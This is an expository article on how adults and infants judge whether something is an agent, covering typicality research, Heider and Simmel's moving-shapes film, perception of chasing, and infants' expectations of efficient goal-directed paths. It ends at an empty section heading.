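# How people judge what counts as an agent: infants, adults, and encounters with machines

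## What it means to judge something an agent

Agency attribution means judging that something acts toward goals of its own, or responding to it as if it did. People attribute agency to one another, to animals, to household machines and to triangles on a screen. Psychologists have studied these judgements since the 1940s, at first with films of moving shapes and later with infants, surveys, robots and chatbots. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions for the separate question of whether a given thing really is an agent.

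Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner bumps into a chair leg, backs off, turns a few degrees and bumps into the leg again. On the fourth attempt it clears the leg and carries on along the wall. Someone watching says that it "wants" to get past the chair. This remark could mean several things, and researchers have used the word "agency" for at least three of them.

### Three senses of agency

The watcher may mean that the machine looks alive. Psychologists use the word animacy for the appearance of being alive and self-moving, which even simple shapes can have. This appearance is hard to reduce to anything simpler. In *Perceiving Agency*, the philosopher Mason Westfall considers why a friend's dog looks animate and the couch does not. Movement cannot be the difference, because a model train also moves, and the dog still looks animate when it lies down for a nap. Unpredictable movement does not explain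 it either, because a plastic bag in a strong wind moves unpredictably without looking animate, while a person walking down the street is easy to predict. Nor does being alive, since most plants do not look animate and some robots do.

The watcher may instead mean that the vacuum is pursuing a goal. Behaviour is goal-directed when it is organised to bring about some end state. The vacuum shows this by changing its path while the end stays the same. When it hits the chair leg, it reverses and tries another angle, whereas a marble would stop there. Something can be goal-directed without looking alive, as a thermostat is when it keeps a room at 20 degrees.

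In a more demanding sense, calling the machine an agent means that it has the capacity to plan a route, act on the plan and hold itself back. A sleeping person has these capacities while doing nothing. Surveys of mind perception, which is the attribution of mental capacities to people, animals and things, mostly use "agency" in this sense, alongside "experience", the capacity to feel. Theriault and Young, in *Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology*, describe agency as the capacity for purposeful action and goal-directed behaviour, which includes both the capacity and the behaviour. The two need separating because someone watching the vacuum can agree that it is trying to reach the far side of the chair and still deny that it planned anything.

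Westfall disputes the idea that looking animate is separate from looking like an agent, arguing that to see animate motion is to see behaviour, and that to see an animate object is to see an agent. On this view, the visual system picks out things that are worth understanding in terms of beliefs and desires. A rival proposal is that people see motion powered by an organism. Westfall objects that a hiker startled by a motionless deer sees something animate but no motion. Even on Westfall's account, if insects are not agents, a possibility that Westfall grants for the sake of argument, then their animate appearance is an illusion. A researcher who knows only that something looked animate to a viewer therefore does not know whether the viewer, on reflection, would credit it with a goal, let alone a plan.

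The field's vocabulary has made these differences harder to see. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024), experts from several disciplines called the terminology extensive and inconsistent, and proposed a shared set of concepts.

### The intentional stance

Many of these researchers use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "the intentional stance". *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes it as a strategy for predicting what a thing will do. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which bases predictions on a thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as designed, as people do when they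 expect an alarm clock to ring. The intentional stance works on people, chess computers and, to a lesser extent, thermostats. Dennett concludes that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

### How researchers measure attribution

The least intrusive method is free description. Participants watch something and say or write what they saw, and coders count how often they used words such as "wants" and "chases" rather than "moves" and "turns". Since the researcher has not mentioned goals, any goals in the description come from the participant. The weakness is that people often use such words metaphorically. Dennett recalls an electrician who, while working out how to protect a water pump, explained that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets "tricked" into a second-best path.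 The electrician may not have thought of lightning as an agent.

Rating scales replace the open question with a direct one. Theriault and Young describe an experiment in which participants watched a video of a robot doing a task, such as clearing dishes from a table, and then rated the extent to which it had a mind of its own, consciousness, intentions, desires and emotions. Ratings are easy to compare across things and people, but the comparison depends on the quality of the questions. Galvez and Hanono (2024) reviewed 501 papers in search of valid and reliable self-report instruments for humanoid robots, and kept 11. They report that most studies in the area rely on verbal measures, but that no standard instrument exists.

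A rating also doesn't show how literally the rater meant it. In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, Datteri (2025) points out that a person in Dennett's framework can ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot without believing that those mental states exist as such. Datteri adds that few studies of human-robot interaction explicitly investigate whether people think robots' minds exist. A high score for "intentions" may therefore come from someone who believes the robot has intentions or from someone who merely finds the word useful.

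Infants cannot report their judgments, so developmental psychologists rely heavily on looking times. In a common version of the method, an infant watches the same event repeatedly until it loses interest. It then sees new events, some that fit the expectation under study and some that violate it. If the infant looks longer at the violations, the researchers infer that it expected something else. This inference is indirect, because an infant may also look longer at an event that contains more movement or is simply new. A careful experimenter therefore has to arrange the events so that these explanations predict the opposite result.

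Reaction times are useful for studying judgements that people make too quickly to report. In one task that Westfall discusses, participants see two photographs of natural scenes side by side and move their eyes as fast as they can to the one with an animal in it. Researchers can compare the speed of these eye movements with that of movements toward a plain coloured shape. Such tasks help researchers study whether people perceive animacy or work it out afterwards. They reveal much less about how people judge goals, and almost nothing about how they judge plans.

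Finally, researchers can watch how people behave toward the thing. An infant who has seen one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push the climber down may reach for one of the two puppets. An adult may lift a chair out of the vacuum's way. Behaviour does not depend on anyone's choice of words, but it also needs interpretation, because the adult may be helping the machine or may just want a clean floor.

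Each method measures something different, so two studies that both report "attribution" may have little in common. In *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke found that researchers differ considerably in how they describe mental state attribution and in the theories and methods they use to study it.

### Typicality

If asked to rate the vacuum's agency on a scale, the watcher might well choose a number near the middle. People give similar answers about ordinary categories. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, partly in work with Carolyn Mervis, showed that people treat membership in categories such as fruit or furniture as a matter of degree. This contradicted the older view that a category has defining features and that everything with those features belongs to it equally.

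The basic evidence is a rating task from Rosch (1975), *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, in which 209 students used a 7-point scale to rate how well members of ten categories fitted their idea of the category. The instructions explained that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese a less doggy one. Students found the task meaningful, and they agreed closely. When Rosch divided them at random into halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher. A thing's typicality is how good an example of its category people take it to be, so a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

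An item can be an atypical member of a category without its membership being in doubt. As Rosch observes in *Principles of Categorization*, English speakers can call a penguin "technically" a bird, but it would be odd to say this of a robin. People agree on which examples of a category are good ones even when they disagree about its boundaries. Participants asked to confirm that an item belongs to a category also respond faster when it is a good example.

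Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, based their explanation of the gradient on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that the things a word refers to need not have any element in common. For example, four items with the features AB, BC, CD and DE form a family in this sense, because each has a feature in common with a neighbour even though no feature is shared by all four.

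To test the idea, Rosch and Mervis asked 400 students to list the attributes of everyday things, with a minute and a half for each. There were 20 items in each of six categories, among them furniture, vehicles and fruit. If *n(a)* is the number of items in a category that have attribute *a*, then an item's family resemblance score is the sum of *n(a)* over all of its attributes. An item scores highly when many others in its category share its attributes. In two of the six categories the students listed no attribute that held for all 20 items, and in the other four they listed just one. The one for fruit was "you eat it", which is also true of other foods. Yet the family resemblance scores followed the typicality ratings closely, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The most typical items also had much more in common with one another than the least typical ones did. For example, the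 five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes and the five least typical shared two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel so sure a category has a common core because they think of its most typical items, which do have one.

A correlation among familiar words could have other causes, so they also built categories from scratch. One consisted of the letter strings JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, with the letters of each string in scrambled order. No letter occurs in all six, but the two middle strings overlap most with the rest. Students who learned to tell such a set from another made an average of 2.8 errors on the middle strings and 5.5 on the outermost ones. After practice, the students classified the middle strings in about 560 milliseconds and the outermost in about 690. They also ranked the middle strings as better examples of the category. These differences did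 not appear in a control set where every string overlapped equally with the others.

Resemblance to contrasting categories also matters. People judged a pictured chair less typical the more attributes it shared with sofas, stools and cushions (a correlation of −0.67), and the correlation was stronger for cars (−0.86). If "agent" is a category of this kind, the vacuum could be a poor example of it because it lacks much of what people and animals share and has a good deal in common with other appliances. That would still leave open whether the concept has an exact definition. Rosch warned that typicality ratings constrain theories of how the mind represents a category but do not amount to such a theory.

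### Four sources of a middling score

A middling score can, however, reflect something other than middling typicality. Suppose four people rate the vacuum's agency from 1 (none) to 7 (full), and rate it again a week later. Their average can be 4 for different reasons, as these invented ratings show.

| Source of the average of 4 | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Poor example | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
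| Uncertain judges | 2, 6, 5, 3 | 5, 3, 2, 6 |
| Disagreement between judges | 1, 7, 1, 7 | 1, 7, 1, 7 |
| Average over several capacities | 4, 4, 4, 4 (each a 7 for steering and a 1 for self-control) | 4, 4, 4, 4 (the same) |

A middling average rating can mean that participants agree the thing is a poor example of an agent, or that they disagree about whether it is an agent at all. In the second case, a researcher who publishes the average without the spread reports an opinion that no participant expressed.

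People often disagree with each other about the same cases they are unsure about themselves. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, had 30 students decide, in two sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. In clear cases, such as whether a chair or a cucumber is furniture, the students agreed with each other and kept their answers. For borderline items, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers. The textbook chapter *The Elements of Cognition* reports that people changed their answers up to 22 percent of the time for borderline items, such as whether an olive is a fruit.

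Repeating the session does not distinguish a poor example from an average over several capacities, because both can produce the same middling score in both weeks. A person who calls the vacuum a poor example has judged it as a whole, whereas an average can be middling because the researcher combined a high rating for one capacity with a low rating for another. The raters themselves may never have thought of the machine as middling. Separate results for each capacity would distinguish the two cases. Repeating the session can also miss uncertain judges, who may mark the midpoint both times to mean "I don't know". To identify them, a researcher needs to offer that answer explicitly or ask how confident they are.

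## Moving shapes seen as alive and purposeful, 1944 to 2011

People know what a robot vacuum cleaner is for, and this may affect how they describe what it does. A cardboard triangle has no known purpose, face or body, so viewers who say that it wants something must be relying largely on how it moves. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, based an experiment on this idea, and researchers still use their film.

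### The film and its viewers

The film lasts about two and a half minutes. Heider and Simmel made it by moving cardboard pieces a short distance across a glass plate between exposures. It shows a large triangle, a small triangle, a disc, and a rectangle with a section that opens and shuts like a door. They included a few human words in their description because a purely geometrical account would have been too hard to follow. The large triangle enters the "house" and shuts the door. The small triangle and the disc appear, and the disc moves into the house while the two triangles fight. The large triangle goes in after the disc and chases it around until the small triangle opens the door and the disc gets out. The large triangle is shut inside for a while, then comes out and chases the other two around the house. After they leave, the large triangle hits the walls of the house until the walls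 break.

The viewers were all undergraduate women, and each saw the film twice. The most informative group for agency attribution is the 34 students whom Heider and Simmel asked only to write down what happened. Thirty-three of them described the shapes as animate beings, mostly as people and in two cases as birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, who arrives with another man. The men fight, the girl takes refuge in a room, and the couple escape. The first man then smashes the walls in a rage. The other student wrote almost entirely about triangles and rectangles, but she called the large triangle "he" near the end.

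The experimenters asked another 36 students to interpret the movements as the actions of persons and then answer ten questions. Their answers show how closely viewers agreed, but not whether people see the shapes as persons spontaneously, since the instructions had told them to. Thirty-five described the large triangle with words such as aggressive, quarrelsome or bully. Thirty-three said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. The students agreed less about the cause of the fight. Half said that two men were fighting over a woman, while 11 blamed the large triangle's character.

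Another 44 students saw the film backwards. Forty-two described human actions, but their stories varied so much that Heider and Simmel did not try to count the answers. One student wrote about a prisoner who escapes an executioner, another about a couple arguing over a child. These students, too, had to say what kind of "person" each shape was, so this result is weaker evidence than the 33 out of 34.

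All of this came from one film, so the result might have depended on something peculiar to it. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* describes a retest some 75 years later with 32 new coloured animations, each designed to depict a social plot. The 66 participants wrote narratives, which the researchers coded for different kinds of social attribution. Participants again attributed social meaning to the shapes without prompting, though some did so much more than others, and the amount also varied by animation. The finding therefore does not depend on the original film. But Heider and Simmel and the makers of the new animations all set out to tell stories with shapes, so the result may not extend to shapes that move in other ways.

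### Which figure caused the movement

Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the film produced their viewers' interpretations, not whether those interpretations were correct. They concluded that the interpretations depended a great deal on which figure the viewer saw as the source of a movement.

Timing sometimes determines which shape viewers see as causing the other to move. In the fight, the large triangle moves quickly up to the small one and stops, and at the moment of contact the small one starts to move in the same direction. Viewers see the large triangle hit the small one. When the film runs backwards, the order of the movements is reversed, and viewers see the small triangle hit the large one.

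All the viewers saw the triangle push or pull the door, whether the film ran forward or backward, even though the two move together and so their timing doesn't show which one moves the other. Heider and Simmel explained that the triangles and the disc move by themselves throughout the film, whereas the door moves only when something is touching it. They predicted that viewers would have seen the door push the triangle if the door had moved by itself elsewhere in the film and the triangle had never moved alone.

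Two figures that move one behind the other without touching are also ambiguous, because the one behind may be chasing or the one in front may be leading. In the forward film, nearly everyone saw the large triangle chase the other two, which fits its earlier victory in the fight. In the reversed film, the pair move behind the large triangle. Nine students clearly indicated who was causing this movement. Four said the pair were chasing the large triangle, and five said it was leading them. Their interpretations fit the rest of their stories. The four who saw a chase had made the large triangle timid, cowardly, cautious or guilty of something, while the five who saw it leading had made it domineering or enterprising.

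Viewers worked out motives from context in a similar way. A disc that crosses into a rectangle could be hiding, looking for something or fleeing. Of the 14 students in the unprompted group who explained why the disc entered the rectangle during the fight, 11 said it was hiding or running for shelter, and two said the large triangle pushed it in.

Viewers of this film therefore need very different amounts of information for different judgements about agency. They can see one shape hit another from an instant of motion, but may need the whole plot to tell whether a shape is chasing another or being led by it.

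### Cues in the motion

The film contains too many simultaneous movements to show which ones matter. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte used much simpler displays in work published in 1946. The 2023 review *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* describes one in which a rectangle stretches and contracts as it advances, like a caterpillar. Observers were surprised and, without prompting, described an animal crawling.

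Michotte's best-known display has two squares. Square A moves up to square B and touches it, and B moves off. Observers see A push B, an impression that Michotte called the launching effect. If B stays still for more than about 140 milliseconds after contact, the impression of a push disappears. If B moves off at about twice A's speed, A seems only to trigger B's movement, and B sometimes looks as though it moves under its own power. In 1968, Kanizsa and Vicario made B much faster than A and had it start before A arrived. Observers now said that B was running away, or that it was afraid.

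In *Perception of animacy from the motion of a single object*, Tremoulet and Feldman (2000) showed viewers a single rigid shape moving across an empty field. The shape changed speed and direction once, and viewers rated how alive it looked. Ratings were higher when the shape accelerated more and turned more sharply. An elongated shape also looked more alive when its long axis pointed along its path, as an animal's body usually does.

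One explanation is that an inanimate object cannot gain speed or turn a corner unless something acts on it, so a viewer who sees no outside cause assumes an inner one. Several other findings in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* fit this account. Szego and Rutherford found that dots moving at a constant speed look more animate when they are faster, and that rising dots look animate more often than falling ones. A disc that moves down and up like a ball can seem to jump rather than bounce, especially when it clearly gains energy over several cycles.

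If viewers are looking for a cause, supplying a physical one should weaken the impression of life. Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, tested how surroundings affect the ratings. In one of their three experiments, they added only a stationary dot and varied its position relative to the moving object's path. Such surroundings could raise or lower the ratings. Ratings fell when an obstacle stood at the point where the object turned, so that the turn looked like a bounce. In related displays with a stationary rectangle, this happened even when the object left the rectangle at an angle that no real collision would produce. Viewers apparently do not check the physics closely, as long as there is something for the object to hit.

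In the 2006 results, ratings of animacy rose and fell with ratings of intentionality. Tremoulet and Feldman concluded that seeing a thing as animate involves, and may even require, crediting it with some minimal mental capacity. This conflicts with the view that an unexplained gain in energy is enough to make something look alive, and is close to Westfall's position that to see something as animate is to see an agent. However, the ratings alone cannot establish such a strong claim, because they could rise and fall together if both depended on the same feature of the display.

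### Chasing

Ratings and descriptions are also limited because they have no correct answers. A viewer who calls a dot purposeful may be reporting how it looks, or may have noticed a sharp turn and reasoned that the experimenter wants to hear about purposes. In 2009, Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl avoided this problem by giving people tasks they could pass or fail. Participants watched identical discs move around a screen and had to detect whether one (the "wolf") was chasing another (the "sheep"). A computer program controlled the wolf, so there was a correct answer.

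The main variable was "chasing subtlety", the largest angle by which the wolf could deviate from a direct path to the sheep. With a subtlety of 0 degrees, the wolf always heads straight for the sheep. With a subtlety of 30 degrees, its heading varies at random within 30 degrees on either side of the direct line. Participants detected the chase well when the subtlety was no more than about 30 degrees, but did little better than guessing from about 60 degrees.

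When the wolf moves one unit at an angle *θ* to the direct line, it gets about cos *θ* units closer to a distant, stationary sheep. If all headings within the permitted angle *σ* are equally likely, the average gain is (sin *σ*)/*σ*, with *σ* in radians. The wolf therefore gains 95 percent of the distance it travels when *σ* is 30 degrees, 83 percent at 60 degrees and 64 percent at 90 degrees. At 60 degrees it still closes in efficiently, but viewers no longer see its path as a chase. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* points out that the impression of chasing does not simply grow with the statistical correlation between the two paths.

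Gao and colleagues then turned the task into a game in which the participant controlled the sheep and had to avoid a wolf that looked the same as the other discs. The wolves that were hardest to avoid moved moderately off a direct path to the sheep, because they approached quickly enough to catch it but were harder to spot than a direct pursuer. Participants noticed a direct pursuer early and steered away from it, while a wolf that deviated widely made too little progress to catch anyone. Gao and colleagues distinguished chasing, which people readily see, from stalking, which they do not.

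In a 2011 follow-up, Gao and Scholl interrupted the wolf's pursuit. Participants did well if the wolf merely stopped or jiggled in place during the interruptions. They did much worse if it wandered at random for extended stretches, which suggests that people treat such motion as evidence against a chase. *Testing model predictions for a chase detection task* describes a later experiment that varied chasing subtlety to test a computational model based on attention, but still calls the mechanisms of chase detection poorly understood.

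People can also see chasing where there is none. In a 2010 experiment by Gao, McCarthy and Scholl, which Westfall discusses, participants moved a cursor around a display full of small arrow-like darts. The darts always moved at random, but when they kept turning to point at the cursor, they seemed to hunt it as a pack, hence the name "wolfpack effect". When they pointed at right angles to the cursor instead, the impression vanished.

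The effect also changed what participants did. In one version of the task, they had to keep the cursor away from both the darts and a red wolf that was actually chasing it. They did best when the darts pointed at right angles to the cursor, significantly worse when the darts pointed at the wolf, and worst when the darts pointed at the cursor. The way a dart pointed did not predict where it would go next, so participants would have done better to ignore it.

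### Whether viewers see agency or infer it

Some psychologists think the visual system itself registers animacy, much as it registers colour or depth. Others think viewers see only shapes and motion, then use their knowledge to interpret them. The 1944 study does not settle the dispute, because Heider and Simmel used "perception" for every cognitive process that follows stimulation of the senses, and their students had unlimited time to write. Michotte favoured the first view, arguing that impressions such as one object pursuing another depend on the arrangement of the stimuli and differ from meanings that people attach to motion through past experience.

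Westfall defends the perceptual view mainly with evidence about speed and attention. In the task with two photographs, people reliably moved their eyes to the one with an animal in about 120 milliseconds. In a separate study, people took 160 to 200 milliseconds on average to look at a diamond of a known colour, which is undisputedly something people perceive. But comparing these figures overstates the difference in speed, because the 120 milliseconds is the earliest point at which correct eye movements clearly outnumbered wrong ones, whereas the figure for colour is an average over all eye movements. The photographs also showed real animals, which people could have recognised by their shapes, so the result does not directly apply to moving triangles.

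In an experiment by Pratt and colleagues, four objects moved around a screen, bumping into each other and the walls, until one changed direction without hitting anything. Participants were then quicker to notice if this object disappeared, or to recognise a shape that appeared inside it. The self-propelled turn had evidently drawn their attention, but any unexpected event might do that, whether or not it looked alive.

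The strongest evidence for the perceptual view comes from tasks in which seeing agency doesn't help people. Van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2016), in *Animacy & Action*, had participants use a cursor to collect dots of "food" that appeared one after another at random places. They collected food less well when darts on the screen turned to face the cursor, although the darts had nothing to do with the task. As in the wolfpack game, deliberate reasoning is an unlikely explanation, because participants had good reason to ignore the darts. Westfall adds that the darts still seem to chase the cursor when one tries to see them as inanimate. The effect is like an optical illusion in that it persists even when the viewer knows about it.

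The visual system might respond only to a simple geometrical pattern, such as several shapes pointing at one spot, with the thought of a hunting pack coming afterwards. Westfall concedes that the results on speed and attention do not by themselves rule this out, and offers a separate argument that people do see agency. Gelman, Premack and Opfer, among others, have argued that viewers take motion to be animate only by inferring its cause, such as a goal. The effect of Tremoulet and Feldman's obstacle fits this view well, since the object's path stayed the same and only the available explanation changed. But it does not refute the perceptual view, because the visual system might itself take nearby obstacles into account.

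Some judgements about moving shapes may depend on perception and others on slower reasoning. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Animacy 'Right Now'*, reasoned that perception works within a window of about three seconds, so slowing a film should disrupt perception but not slower reasoning. They showed people clips at normal or half speed during an unrelated visual search, then asked a surprise question. Some clips resembled the 1944 film, and people had to identify actions such as stalking or arguing. Other clips showed an agent moving among three food trucks, and people had to infer which truck it preferred. Researchers model this kind of problem as inverse planning (finding the goal that would make the observed actions a good plan). People identified actions less accurately at half speed than at normal speed, but inferred preferences equally well at both speeds.

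Tang and colleagues conclude that understanding what an agent is doing depends more on perception, while working out what it prefers depends more on general reasoning. However, playing the clips at half speed not only stretched the action beyond three seconds but may also have removed a cue, since faster objects look more animate. The division still matches the 1944 reports, in which nearly everyone saw blows being struck but students gave different reasons for the fight.

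### Whether people see too many agents

Heider and Simmel's result can give the impression that people see agents almost everywhere. Evolution gives a reason to expect this, because, as the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie pointed out, mistaking a bear for a boulder is far more dangerous to a hiker than mistaking a boulder for a bear. A visual system shaped by this difference in risk would produce many false alarms. On this view, seeing jealous rage in a cardboard triangle is a harmless by-product.

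The film is weak evidence for such errors, because people can describe a triangle as a villain without believing that it is one. One of the 1944 students was plainly telling a story about shapes when she called the small triangle and the disc "lovers in the two-dimensional world, no doubt", and joked about having missed their exact conversation. The viewers were also selective, giving motives to the triangles and the disc but not to the door, which moved too. And the film's makers had designed it to suggest a fight and a chase, so viewers who reported these had understood it as intended.

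Random motion is a better test of whether people over-attribute agency to anything that seems to move by itself, since it contains no plot to recover. Discs that wander and turn for no visible reason give little impression of agency, whereas over-attribution would make them look like a crowd of animals. The darts in the wolfpack experiments moved at random under their own power in every condition, but people saw a hunt only when the darts also faced the cursor. Tremoulet and Feldman found that one unexplained turn was enough to make a single shape look more alive, which complicates this argument somewhat. However, their result compares ratings of different paths, and one path can be rated higher than another without looking very much alive.

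Gao and colleagues' tasks counted both false alarms and misses. People saw pursuit in darts that were not pursuing anything. They also missed wolves that were closing in on their target at 60 degrees of subtlety, which got them caught in the game. Reliance on a few visible cues, such as a direct path and a shape that faces its target, explains both errors, whereas a general bias toward seeing agents would explain only the first.

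## Infants and the efficient path to a goal, 1995 to 2003

Adults who see one disc chase another may be carrying over a habit from decades of watching people and animals pursue things. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, argues instead that certain patterns of motion suggest a goal to any viewer, even one who knows little about human behaviour. If so, young infants should attribute goals to animated shapes as readily as to people. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely tested this prediction with colleagues in a series of experiments that began in 1995.

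Researchers needed a test that could show more than an interest in outcomes. In a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys. When the toys then swapped places, infants looked longer if the hand went to the old place and grasped the other toy. They had evidently linked the hand to the toy rather than to the location. Csibra objects that this does not show they understood the reach as a means of getting the toy. Someone who sees an action as a means to an end expects it only when the end requires it. People pull the cork out of a full wine bottle, for example, but not out of an empty one. A stricter test therefore changes the surroundings so that a familiar action becomes unnecessary, and measures whether infants still expect it.

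### The barrier experiment

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, gave 12-month-olds a test of this kind. The infants watched a computer animation of a small circle and a large circle with a rectangle between them. The small circle approached, jumped over the rectangle and touched the large circle. The animation repeated until the infants lost interest. The researchers then removed the rectangle and showed two new events in random order. In one, the small circle jumped as before, now over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

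The infants looked significantly longer at the jump than at the straight path. The straight path did not revive their interest at all, according to Gergely in *What should a robot learn from an infant*. If infants simply looked longer at what is new, they would have preferred the straight path, which they had never seen. The result fits the idea that they had understood the jump as a way past an obstacle, and so expected the straight path and found the jump odd.

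Infants might also prefer watching jumps to straight lines. To check this, the researchers showed a control group an animation in which the small circle made the same jump, but the rectangle stood behind it, out of its way. These infants then saw the same two test events as the first group and looked equally long at both. A general preference for jumps would have appeared in this group too, as would any effect of the rectangle's disappearance, since it disappeared for both groups. The groups differed in whether the rectangle had blocked the direct route.

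The control leaves one difference in familiarity, because only the control infants had already seen a jump over empty space. The case for the researchers' interpretation therefore depends partly on later experiments that used other events.

### Action, goal and constraints

Gergely and Csibra explain these results with what they call the teleological stance. An observer taking this stance interprets behaviour by relating an action, a goal and the physical constraints of the situation, without attributing mental states. In the barrier experiment, the action is the jump, the goal is contact with the large circle, and the constraint is the rectangle in the way.

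The principle of rational action connects the three. It holds that actions serve to bring about future states, and that an agent brings them about by the most efficient means available in its situation. An observer who applies the principle accepts an end state as the goal of a behaviour if and only if the behaviour is an efficient way to reach it under the constraints of the situation. A jump is efficient when a barrier is in the way, but not when the barrier stands elsewhere. This would explain why the control infants formed no expectation about what the circle would do next. Csibra describes the stance as a bias in how infants interpret events, so it does not require them to reason explicitly.

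Observers need such a principle because goals and actions do not determine each other. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, give the example of a friend who is going to make coffee. The friend could start by planting a coffee plant in the garden or designing a new machine. Nobody expects this, but either might eventually produce coffee, so the goal alone does not rule them out. Assuming that agents act efficiently narrows the possibilities, and researchers later built this assumption into mathematical models of inverse planning.

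Since the principle links three elements, an observer who knows two of them can work out the third. In the barrier experiment, the infants could see the goal and the constraints (an empty field, once the rectangle was gone) and had to predict the action. Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003) tested the other two inferences in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*.

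Their first experiment did not show infants the goal. A large ball followed a small one, which slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers. The large ball was too big to follow it through, so it went around the barriers and continued in the direction the small one had taken. Both left the screen before infants could see the large ball catch the small one. The researchers then gave two groups of 12-month-olds different tests. For one group they widened the gap, and these infants looked longer when the large ball repeated its detour than when it went straight through. For the other group they revealed the area where the balls had disappeared and showed the small ball stopping there. These infants looked longer when the large ball went past the small one than when it stopped beside it. Both results make sense if the infants had worked out that the large ball was trying to catch the small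 one.

In the second of these tests, a ball that keeps going may simply be more interesting to watch than one that stops. Laura Wagner and Susan Carey identified this weakness, and in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events* (2005) they repeated the test with a control for total motion. They also added a condition in which the event did not begin with a chase, to see whether infants preferred one ending regardless of what came before. Csibra reports that they replicated the original result.

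In the second experiment of 2003, infants could not at first see whether anything constrained the ball's path. The ball approached another ball by jumping, while a screen hid the space beneath the jump. Once the screen was gone, infants saw either an obstacle or an empty space, and twelve-month-olds looked longer at the empty space. Csibra points out that an empty space breaks no physical law, so knowledge of how objects behave gives infants no reason to be surprised by it. They would be surprised only if they expected the ball to have had a reason to jump.

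Nine-month-olds failed both tasks, even though infants of that age pass the original barrier test. Infants can apparently judge an action against a visible goal and surroundings some months before they can infer an unseen goal or obstacle.

### Whether "shortest path" would do

In most of these animations, the efficient route was also the shortest one. The psychologist Paul Harris suggested to Gergely that infants might rely on a simple rule that things take the shortest path to their target, rather than on a general idea of efficiency.

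Csibra and Gergely reply in *Teleological understanding of actions* that this rule already includes a goal, because a path can be the shortest only relative to an endpoint. Their reply answers anyone who would use the rule to deny that infants attribute goals, but it does not show that infants have a broader notion of efficiency. They tried to show that in a 1998 experiment.

They showed 12-month-olds a rectangle that crawled like a worm through a gap in a wall to reach a circle. The gap was sometimes wide and sometimes so narrow that the rectangle had to squeeze through with visible effort. For the experimental group, the gap was the only way to the other side. For the control group, the upper part of the wall was missing, so the rectangle could have taken a longer but easier route, but it never did. Both groups then saw a wall with two gaps, a narrow one on the direct line and a wide one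 further down. Each of the two test events lasted 7.5 seconds.

Infants in the experimental group looked longer when the rectangle squeezed through the narrow gap than when it took the longer, easier route. They seem to have expected the rectangle to save effort rather than distance. The control group showed the opposite pattern, and the difference between the groups was significant (F(1, 38) = 8.35, p < .01).

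The control group's pattern is harder to explain. Gergely suggests that the infants either thought the rectangle had a habit of squeezing or assumed it had a good reason they could not see. But the control infants of 1995 also saw a shape make an unnecessary effort, and they formed no expectation. If infants can always assume a hidden reason, the principle of rational action no longer rules out any behaviour. Gergely and Csibra would need to explain when infants make this assumption and when they give up on finding a goal. The statistical test compared the two groups with each other, so it does not by itself show that the control group had a firm expectation.

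Infants also consider efficiency when they watch people. Csibra describes an experiment by Woodward and Sommerville in which 12-month-olds saw a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out the toy inside. The experimenters then swapped the toys. Infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before than when it touched the box that now held the original toy, suggesting that they expected the hand to go for the same toy. When the toys had been in front of the boxes from the start, so that opening a box was pointless, infants formed no such expectation.

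Further support comes from infants' own actions rather than their looking times. In a study by Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király, 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light box by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69 percent of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she had been using both hands to hold a blanket around her shoulders, only a minority did. The infants apparently thought she had used her forehead because her hands were occupied, and saw no need to copy her since their own hands were free.

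### Goals without the usual signs of an agent

The small circle in the 1995 study moved by itself, and adults take self-propelled movement as a sign of life. Many psychologists in the 1990s thought that infants looked for a thing's goal only after identifying it as self-moving. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Goal attribution without agency cues*.

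In the first experiment, nine-month-olds applied the principle of rational action, but six-month-olds did not. (Later work by Csibra and others lowered the age to about six months.) In the second, the researchers removed the cues to agency, including any evidence that the shape had set itself in motion. Infants still attributed a goal to the shape when they had only the information needed to judge whether its route was efficient. In the third, the researchers ruled out the explanation that infants had seen signs of agency in one object on the screen and extended them to the other.

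They concluded that infants' early psychological reasoning rests on a principle rather than on cues. Infants attribute a goal to anything whose behaviour satisfies the principle, instead of starting with a class of things, such as people or animals, that have goals. Self-propulsion still has some effect, since 12-month-olds attribute goals more readily to shapes that move by themselves than to shapes that another object has launched.

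The obstacle's role separates two of the senses of agency that the robot vacuum illustrated, animacy and goal-directedness. Tremoulet and Feldman's adult viewers rated a shape as less alive when an obstacle seemed to account for its turn. In the infant experiments, an obstacle made a goal more plausible because it justified the detour. An obstacle can therefore weaken the impression of animacy when it looks like the physical cause of a movement, and strengthen the impression of goal-directedness when it looks like the reason for the movement.

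### Goals or minds

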